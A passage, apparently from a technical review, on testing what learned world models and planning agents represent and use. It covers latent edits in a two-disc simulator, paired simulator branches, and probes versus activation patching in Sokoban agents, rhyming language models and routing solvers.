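If v and w are both 1, raising w to 2 immediately changes the decoded velocity to 2, but one step later w is 1 again and the ball continues on its original path. Pushing a latent along a probe's direction can fail the same way, because the probe may be decoding a copy that the dynamics model never uses.

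### The released edit

Let z_F be the latent after the factual history, meaning what really happened up to step t. The experimenter adds an edit δz,

z* = z_F + δz,

and lets the model run for H steps with no new observations and no further edits. Call the decoded predictions R_H(z*). The experimenter also makes the corresponding change in the simulator and runs it for H steps, which gives the counterfactual trajectory Y_CF. The model passes if

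R_H(z*) ≈ Y_CF

within error limits set beforehand. Latent rollout consistency also scores predictions over many steps, but it uses only episodes that really happened.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran this test in a simulated square arena where two discs move and collide. Their model is a recurrent network with a latent of 192 numbers. It receives noisy positions and velocities, as numbers rather than images, at steps 0 to 4 and step 7, but not at steps 5 and 6. The edit takes place at step 7, and the model then predicts 12 steps without further observations. Each edit changes the horizontal or vertical velocity of one disc by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, in either direction.

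Before editing any latent, Liu and Chen gave the model the changed velocity as an ordinary observation at step 7 and let it run. All six models in the main experiment passed, and the three they kept for the final test succeeded in at least 92.2% of cases in every group. Without this check, a failed edit could mean that the model can't predict that future from any latent. They also added the full difference between the two latents, z_CF − z_F, to the factual latent. The result is exactly z_CF, so the predictions must match those from z_CF, and this step only checks the editing code.

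### Fitting the edit

Adding the full difference requires computing the counterfactual latent first, and it doesn't show how small a change would be enough. Liu and Chen therefore looked for a smaller edit that they could calculate from the request alone:

1. For 1,024 pairs of factual and counterfactual runs, compute the difference Δz = z_CF − z_F.
2. Stack the differences as rows of a matrix and use a singular value decomposition to find the r perpendicular directions that capture most of their squared length. These directions form the columns of a 192 × r matrix U_r, and r is the rank of the edit.
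3. Express each difference in these directions as r coefficients, c = U_rᵀΔz.
4. Fit a ridge regression that predicts c from 12 numbers: the discs' eight positions and velocities, and the requested change to each of the four velocity components.
5. For a new case, predict the coefficients ĉ and set z* = z_F + U_r ĉ.

The regression is linear apart from a constant, so it can do little of the dynamics model's computation. For example, it can't calculate whether and when the discs will collide, so the dynamics model has to do that.

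### Results across models

Liu and Chen tried ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32. They counted an edit as successful only if five errors were all below their limits. The errors covered the edited velocity, related quantities such as the distance between the discs, the variables that should have stayed the same, the later trajectory, and the physical consistency of the predictions. To pass, a model had to succeed in at least 80% of cases without a collision and at least 80% of cases with one. Rank 4 was the smallest at which two of three models passed.

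They then froze the method and trained three new models, fitting a new U₄ and a new regression for each.

| New model | Success without a collision | Success with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The first two models passed, meeting the requirement of two out of three that Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three models. Edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also met the control criteria.

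However, the error limits were loose compared with the smaller edits. In cases without a collision, the edited velocity could be off by about 0.16 and still pass, and two of the three edit sizes were smaller than that. If the model's own errors were small, an unedited latent could pass at both of those sizes. With the three sizes equally common, making no edit would then pass in about 67% of cases, hardly worse than the third model's 71.1%. Separate results for each edit size would show how precisely the edits work.

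Other tests suggest that the edit can work at different time steps and for kinds of changes it was not fitted on. Liu and Chen refitted it at each step from 5 to 9, and also reused the step-7 version unchanged at the other four steps. Two of the three models passed every time. Liu and Chen then tried to change both velocity components of a disc, although they had fitted the edit only on changes to one. In the typical model, 90.1% of these edits succeeded, compared with 97.0% when the model observed the new velocities directly.

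Liu and Chen tested position edits by shifting one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. In all three models, the edited latents stayed within the error limits, but so did unedited latents and random edits. No model passed the check that compares the intended edit with an edit to the wrong disc. These results are unsurprising if the limits were the same as for velocity edits, because a position could then be off by more than 0.20 and still count as correct. The test therefore shows neither that the edit works for positions nor that the latent doesn't encode them. Shifts well above the error limit would be more informative.

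### Where the edit goes

*Compact but Moving*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, traces what happens to the edit as the model runs. For example, a ball moving along a line could have the latent (p, v), its position and velocity, with p′ = p + v and v′ = v at each step. Adding 1 to the velocity makes the edited latent differ from the original by (0, 1). After k steps the difference is (k, 1), because the faster ball has moved k units further. The share of the difference's squared length that lies along the original direction is 1/(k² + 1), which is half after one step and 0.7% after twelve. But applying the dynamics to the direction (0, 1) for k steps also gives (k, 1), which captures the whole difference.

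For a nonlinear network, the corresponding calculation uses Jacobians. J_k is the matrix of derivatives of the model's one-step update, evaluated at step k of the unedited run. Multiplying these matrices,

Φ_k = J_{k−1} ⋯ J₁J₀,

gives a linear approximation of how a small change at the start has altered the latent k steps later. The directions Φ_k U₄ span the transported subspace. If δ_k is the actual difference between the edited and unedited latents, and the columns of Q_k are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the transported subspace, then the two shares are

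‖U₄ᵀδ_k‖² / ‖δ_k‖² and ‖Q_kᵀδ_k‖² / ‖δ_k‖².

The table gives the range of the medians for three models.

| Steps after the edit | Share in the original four directions | Share in the transported directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% to 13.7% | 86.9% to 97.4% |
| 12 | 1.4% to 10.6% | 87.8% to 98.3% |

Four random directions out of 192 would contain 2.1% of a difference on average, so in some models almost nothing recognisable remained in the original directions after a single step. These figures come from the same 1,024 cases used to fit the edit. On separate cases in nine models, the transported directions captured 90.7% to 98.7% of the difference.

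To see whether the transported part still does its job, they replaced the edited latent at step k with the linear prediction, z_F,k + Φ_k δ₀, and let the model continue. They measured

recovery = (e_F − e_T) / (e_F − e_P),

where e_F, e_P and e_T are the errors of the unedited, edited and restarted runs. A recovery of 1 means that the restart did as well as the edit. The medians ranged from 0.744 to 1.034. The errors are relative to the model's own prediction when it observes the changed velocity, not to the simulator, so this score doesn't measure physical accuracy.

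An LSTM with a 384-dimensional latent behaved similarly. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 were too small, so the experiment used rank 6. The edit also came from the LSTM's own counterfactual latent instead of being calculated from the request. The result therefore supports the account of how an edit propagates, but it doesn't show that the LSTM's latent is equally easy to edit.

The linear approximation is better at finding the right directions than at predicting the size of the effect. For full-strength edits, its error in predicting the change in the next eight outputs ranged from 19% to 116% of the true change, where predicting no change would give 100%. The errors were larger when there was a collision.

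### Why four directions are not a four-variable state

A set of variables is a state only if it is enough to calculate its own next values and everything the model goes on to predict. The rank-4 result does not show that four variables are enough to do this for the discs. In the ball example, one direction is enough to edit the velocity, but predicting where the ball will be also requires its position. The two discs likewise have eight position and velocity components, and all eight affect whether they collide.

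The number four may reflect the choice of edits. There were four velocity components to change, two for each disc, and if the latent responds to each in roughly its own direction, four directions are needed. An experiment that also changed positions might need more. (Liu and Chen didn't test rank 3, so the true minimum for their own edits could be lower than 4.)

Applying the edit also requires more information than the four coefficients. The regression needs the discs' full physical state to choose them, and Φ_k depends on the entire latent at every step of the unedited run. The same four coefficients can cause a collision in one episode and none in another. Liu and Chen therefore describe the four directions as an entry point into the model's dynamics. One could directly test the stronger claim, that the four coordinates are a state, by giving two latents the same four coordinates but different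 values in the other 188 dimensions. If the claim were true, the model would predict the same future from both.

### Training on counterfactual episodes

The success of these edits may depend on how Liu and Chen trained the models. Half of each training batch consisted of counterfactual episodes, in which a disc's velocity changed abruptly at one step and the simulator continued from there. So the models had practice predicting what follows such a change, which an ordinary agent would lack. Liu and Chen also trained models on factual episodes alone, and these successfully predicted the consequences in 88.1% of cases when shown a change to both velocity components of a disc. That is encouraging, but Liu and Chen didn't try the rank-4 edit on these models.

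The models also received velocities directly. Agents that learn from images have to infer them, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that they often do so poorly. The arena has only two objects and no randomness. Both papers are preprints by the same researchers and use the same simulator, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. The experiments involve no actions, so they can't show whether a model predicts the effects of actions, which planning requires.

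### Paired simulator branches

To measure the effect of an action, one can save the simulator's state and run it twice from there with different actions. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save everything that could influence the outcome, including the state of the random number generator. One branch takes an action a and the other a reference action a₀, usually doing nothing. All later actions are the same in both. The true and predicted effects are then

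Δz = z_a − z_a₀ and Δẑ = ẑ_a − ẑ_a₀,

where z_a and z_a₀ encode the two real outcomes, and ẑ_a and ẑ_a₀ are the model's predictions. Sharing the random draws makes chance events cancel. If the branches drew independent noise of variance σ², the difference between them would contain noise of variance 2σ².

A model can predict well and still be wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose 99% of the variance in the next latent comes from scenery that moves regardless of what the agent does, and 1% comes from the agent's action. A model that predicts the scenery perfectly and ignores the action has a latent rollout consistency of 99%, but it predicts the same result for every action, so a planner could not use it to choose between actions.

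Resani and Shi mainly use the pairs for training. In a synthetic experiment, the latent had seven slots, four for objects in a ring and three for nuisance variables that the action couldn't affect. An action pushed one object without specifying which, and the effect then spread around the ring. The nuisance variables were strongly correlated with the action during training, and the correlation was reversed at test time. Some models passed the action to every slot, while others had an entry mask, a module meant to select the slot where the action enters.

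| Model | Mask picks the pushed object | Prediction error (× 10⁻³) | Effect error (× 10⁻³) | False effect on nuisance variables (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action to all slots | no mask | 3.14 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Action to all slots, trained on effects | no mask | 2.67 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| Mask | 0% | 8.70 | 11 | 25 |
| Mask, trained on effects | 0% | 8.55 | 10 | 16 |
| Mask, trained on effects and entry points | 99.95% | 3.43 | 0.93 | 9.1 |

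The second model had the lowest prediction error and the lowest effect error, and it predicted the smallest false effects on the nuisance variables. Resani and Shi write that it "has no notion of where an action enters", but this follows from its design, which has no mask to score, and not from a failed test. The model may well represent which object the action pushes, in a form that the experiment didn't look for. One could search its latent for that information with a probe, then use a swap to test whether the model uses it.

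The masks are a clearer case of a misleading label. Without training on entry points, they sent every action to a nuisance variable. Training on effects didn't correct this, because a later module could move the effect to the right object wherever the action had entered. Training on entry-point labels did correct it. Resani and Shi took these labels from the slots that changed first in each pair. They also lowered the mask's temperature, which makes its choice sharper, but ran no control for that change. High prediction errors were some sign that the masks were faulty. But the best mask still had a higher prediction error than the two models with no mask, so choosing the model with the lowest error would not have found it.

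In another synthetic test, Resani and Shi tried to recover which object affects which from the order in which the objects responded. When they recorded the world less often, so that up to four stages of an effect fell within one recorded step, the score for recovering direct links dropped from 0.999 to 0.337. The prediction error didn't reveal this failure, as it stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105. At the lower frame rate, a push that passes from A to B to C can look the same as one that passes from A to B and from A to C separately.

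The results from images are mixed. Resani and Shi fine-tuned LeWM on pairs from Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a block, and compared it with a version trained on the same images but not on their differences. Training on effects lowered the effect error by 28.4%, measured in each model's own latent space. But on new pairs not selected by outcome, the error in the block's predicted movement was 3% higher in the cases where the block moved. Training and testing on natural action sequences gave a more consistent gain, lowering the error by 13.5%.

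In CausalWorld, a robot simulator, models trained on effects from the start predicted the effects of actions about 20% more accurately when the physics changed, but their error in predicting what actually happened rose by more than 50%. Fine-tuning an existing model avoided that increase in error but improved the predictions of effects less. When Resani and Shi added training on effects to a planner that uses LeWM, its success rate stayed within three percentage points of the original.

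## Replacing and patching plans to test a planner

Predictions of what each action would lead to are useful only if the agent chooses between them. For a module labelled as a planner, the claims of content, use and function become more specific:

- Content: the interface represents future actions, or the states they will lead to.
- Use: the agent's next action depends on that content.
- Comparison (the function claim): the content came from comparing possible futures, and not from a learned habit that goes straight from a situation to a route.

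*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. This doesn't require a separate dynamics model. MuZero's search compares futures by design, but in a network without a built-in search, comparison is the hardest of the three claims to test.

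### Why patching can't establish comparison

Suppose one part of a network, G, turns the situation x into a plan p, and another part, F, turns the plan into an action a:

p = G(x), a = F(p).

Patching replaces p with a different plan p′, and the action becomes F(p′), which does not depend on G. Two agents with the same F therefore respond identically to every patch, even if one searches thousands of routes and the other looks up its route in a table.

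For example, if we write "left" into the latent where the corridor agent stores its turn, the agent turns left, whether its encoder normally works out the turn or looks it up in a table of keys and layouts.

To test for comparison, an experimenter has to change what G works on, how long it works, or the steps inside it.

| Test | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|
| Decode future actions with a probe | Content |
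| Patch in another plan and see whether the agent carries it out | Content and use |
| Supply correct commands from outside | Use, and the quality of the learned plans |
| Block a route or change the goal after a plan has formed | Comparison, indirectly |
| Allow extra computation before the first move | Comparison, indirectly |
| Change how the network evaluates one candidate route | Comparison, most directly |

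### Reading and steering plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent called DRC, a recurrent network that receives an 8 × 8 board and chooses a move without a separate dynamics model or search. Each of its three layers has a latent with 32 numbers for each square, and the network updates these latents three times per move.

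They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and read only the activations for the square in question. They did far better than probes given the raw board, and the predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

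To test whether the agent uses the plans that the probe decodes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the latent along the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

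| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often on the agent's route. Their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some of them must have worked much of the time. Disturbing the latent along the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent take the only other route. The clearest evidence of use comes from the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never succeeded. But the experimenters repeated the "never" edits at every step, so these results don't show that the agent would keep a plan written into it only once.

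Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that much of a similar DRC agent's plan can be read directly from its channels, without a probe. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square, one per channel. A high value in a "box right" channel at a square, for example, means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. The paper classifies 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, which contain future movements of the agent or the boxes.

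They then erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute their values from the current observation and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The groups differ in size, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

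Editing the box channels to force a different next action worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for edits based on box probes. Editing the channels that represent the agent's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe-based edits. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight the probes give to channels that correlate with the plan but don't control the action.

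### Rhymes that a probe can predict

A language model writing a rhyming couplet might choose the last word of the second line before it starts that line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for such plans in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes to predict each model's eventual rhyming word from its activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes were clearly more accurate than probes at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

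To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui copied activations from a donor couplet into a recipient couplet whose first line ended in a different rhyme. The donor's first line might end in "fear" and the recipient's in "fright". If the copied activations control the rhyme, the recipient's second line should now rhyme with "fear". One patched model did continue with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often this happened when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position.

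| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other 11 models, patching the line break produced the donor's rhyme in 0% to 7% of completions. Rhyme information is available at the line break, but replacing it there changes almost nothing in most models. A study using only probes would have found signs of planning in all three large models.

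These failed patches don't prove that the models never read the line break, because later positions could still attend to the original word, a redundancy like that in Liang and Pan's small transformer. Blocking attention to the original word and then patching the line break would show whether the models can use the second copy when the original is unavailable.

Gemma-3-27B does use the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the last word lost its influence around layer 30, while the line break's effect rose and peaked at 63% at layer 33. They traced the transfer to five attention heads. Patching only the route from the last word through these heads to the line break gave the donor's rhyme 57% of the time. Patching through the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect. The experiments used only five pairs of couplets, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90%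 across pairs.

It is unclear whether Gemma stores a planned word. Ma and Rui counted any word that rhymed with the donor's, so the copied activations may contain only the sound of the word the model has just read. The model could then select a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. A better test would use two first lines that share a rhyme but make different words likely at the end of the second line, such as "night" and "light". If the activations contain a planned word, swapping them should change which word the model writes.

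### Looking ahead in chess and routing

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) had already combined probes and patching to look for plans in the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. According to Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Jenner's team could decode the best move several turns ahead with a linear probe, and in some positions the network needed this information to choose its current move.

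Askari and colleagues applied the approach to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every point once and returns to the start. Their networks build the tour one point at a time. One of them, LEHD, has a small encoder and a six-layer decoder that processes the remaining points again at every step. At each step, a linear probe ranked the unvisited points by how likely LEHD was to visit them a given number of steps later. The correct answer was the point LEHD went on to visit at that later step, even if a shorter tour existed, because a network's plan can be a bad one.

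On tours of 100 points, probes in the fifth decoder layer identified the first upcoming point 95.6% of the time, the second 86.0%, the third 58.1% and the fifth 22.4%. Because a solver that always went to the nearest point might be easy to predict without planning, Askari and colleagues repeated the test on steps where LEHD did not choose the nearest point. Accuracy was still 68.4% for the second point and 39.4% for the third.

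For the causal test, they let the solver continue from LEHD's second choice for the next point, which gave an alternative route. They then pushed the latents of the second to fifth points on that route along the probes' directions, leaving both candidates for the next point unedited. This shifted LEHD's preference towards its second choice. Random pushes, and pushes to points further along the route, made little difference. LEHD's next move therefore depends on information about points it would visit later.

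### Commands from a human or an oracle

Some robots and software agents have a planner that issues commands, such as "open the drawer", and an executor that carries them out. An experimenter can keep the executor and replace the planner with a human or an oracle, which is a program that has access to a correct plan. This is ground-truth substitution applied to the planner's output.

As with the true simulator, a gain points to errors in the part replaced, but an unchanged success rate is harder to interpret. The executor may be limiting performance. If a task takes five commands and the executor completes each with a probability of 0.9, even a flawless plan succeeds only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. When the learned planner already reaches 57%, a better planner could add only about two percentage points, so further work should go into the executor.

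The executor might also be ignoring its commands and choosing actions from its camera images. To check this, the experimenter can give it commands meant for other tasks. If success stays near 57%, the agent doesn't need its planner, even if the planner's commands look sensible.

A learned planner can also do better than the oracle. Suppose a robot can reach a cup by lifting a lid or by opening a drawer. The oracle chooses the lid because it takes fewer movements, which would be the best plan for a perfect executor. But this executor succeeds with the lid 60% of the time and with the drawer 90% of the time, so a planner that has learned to choose the drawer succeeds 30 percentage points more often. Co-adaptation could also make the learned planner outperform the oracle, if the oracle words its commands in a way that was rare in the executor's training.

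Two changes to the oracle help separate these explanations. Phrasing its plan in commands taken from the learned planner removes the difference in wording. Choosing between plans by the executor's measured success rates lets the oracle account for what the executor does well. If the learned planner still performs better, the supposedly correct plans probably contain errors, or the oracle may lack information that the planner has.

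Bush and colleagues did something similar inside a single network. In Sokoban levels that the agent normally failed, they steered its latent towards a correct solution, and its behaviour again changed as expected. If an agent can carry out a better plan than its own, its executor works, at least for those levels. But these substitutions don't show how the learned planner arrives at its plans. The planner that chose the drawer could have compared the two options or acquired a habit of choosing drawers.

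### When a habit performs well

Good results on familiar problems can come from habit as well as planning. Another solver in the study by Askari and colleagues, POMO, tends to build its tours clockwise around the starting point, however the nearby points are arranged. Probes recovered little information about its choices beyond the next one. Yet on evenly scattered sets of 100 points, the size used in training, POMO's tours were only 0.85% longer than the best possible, compared with 0.57% for LEHD. On 1,000 points, the figures were 51.84% for POMO and 3.21% for LEHD. The two networks were also trained by different methods, so the gap may not come entirely from planning.

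Changing the goal separates them more directly. Every tour must end where it began, so the starting point is also the destination. During a tour, Askari and colleagues replaced the latent of the starting point with that of another point already visited. They compared the order in which the solver visited the remaining points with the original order and with its reverse. They scored each comparison by the length of the longest sequence of points that the two orders share, as a fraction of the whole.

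| Angle between old and new destination | LEHD, original order | LEHD, reversed order | POMO, original order | POMO, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 0.769 | 0.147 | 0.963 | 0.030 |
| 150° to 180° | 0.391 | 0.544 | 0.963 | 0.052 |

When the new destination lay in roughly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining points in reverse, while POMO kept to its original order. We would expect a solver that considers how the tour will end to respond as LEHD did. But a simple rule, such as leaving points near the destination until last, could produce the same reversal without comparing any tours.

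In another experiment, Askari and colleagues again took the route that started with LEHD's second choice and moved its later points closer together, leaving the two candidates for the next point in place. LEHD's preference shifted towards the second choice, and POMO's shifted much less. This is better evidence of comparison than pushing latents, because the network had to compute the effects of the new layout itself.

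However, moving the later points further apart had no clear effect on LEHD. A solver that compared the lengths of two routes might be expected to respond whether the points were moved closer together or further apart. This prediction is not entirely clear, because every tour has to visit every point, so moving the points changes the length of both alternatives. Calculating the best tour through each candidate before and after the move would show how far the preference should shift. It would also help rule out the possibility that LEHD just tends to move towards places where points are close together.

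### Blocked routes and extra time

Bush and colleagues changed Sokoban levels after the agent had formed a plan. In five examples, they added a wall across the planned route, and the agent found another route within a few steps each time. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the agent switched to it in only three. The examples were handmade, so we can't use them to estimate how often the agent would adapt in general.

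The successful changes fit a planner, but they also fit a habit that maps the current board to a suitable route at every step. The two failures to take a shortcut are harder to explain this way, because the habit should produce the shorter route as soon as the wall is gone. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. A larger test should include walls placed away from the planned route, which should leave the plan unchanged.

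Another test is to give a network more computation steps before it must act, which should improve its performance if it refines its plan step by step. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves at the start of 1,000 episodes, which allowed 15 extra updates of its latent. Over those updates, the decoded plans steadily became better at predicting what the agent went on to do. Extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage of training when its plans became decodable.

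They then designed levels in which the obvious first move was a mistake. A box stood next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, but pushing it onto the target would shut the agent out of the corridor. A second box and target were at the far end, so the agent had to clear the entrance first. With corridors of length 2, 6, 10 and 14, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 extra moves of thinking time to solve at least half of the levels.

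A search that works back from the far end of the corridor would produce this pattern, but so would a simpler habit of not blocking corridors that contain boxes. The network passes information mainly between neighbouring squares, so a more distant box takes longer to affect its choice at the entrance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the network computes its choice gradually than that it compares alternatives.

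### Intervening on the comparison itself

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a comparison in the DRC network's weights. They found connections that extend a route one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels, and the same connections carry these values back along the route, weakening it until another can take over. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other, and the stronger one remains.

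Each step in this account predicts the result of an intervention. In one level, the network extended a route back from the target until the route hit a wall, then abandoned it and found another. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative value at the wall positive, the network kept the first route and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this intervention at moments in 512 levels when part of a route had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in channels for the distant future and in 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. They note that negative values in the latter channels also serve other purposes.

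In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. Cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. These experiments are much stronger evidence than a successful patch that the network compares candidate plans, because they change how it evaluates the candidates and then let it form the plan itself.

However, the network's comparison doesn't fully match the reward. Each move in Sokoban loses 0.1 points, so a planner that compared expected rewards would prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal routes. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes for one box, 13 and 7 squares long, each ending two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which would lose about 0.6 more points. The researchers conclude that the path channels don't represent length, and that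 the agent usually takes short routes because those are the first to connect a box to a target.

Taufeeque and colleagues still regard the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Their evidence suggests that it searches by building several routes, rejecting impossible ones and selecting one of the rest. The label "planner" fits this agent less well if it means a module that ranks futures by expected reward. Someone who relied on that meaning would wrongly predict that the agent takes the 7-square route.
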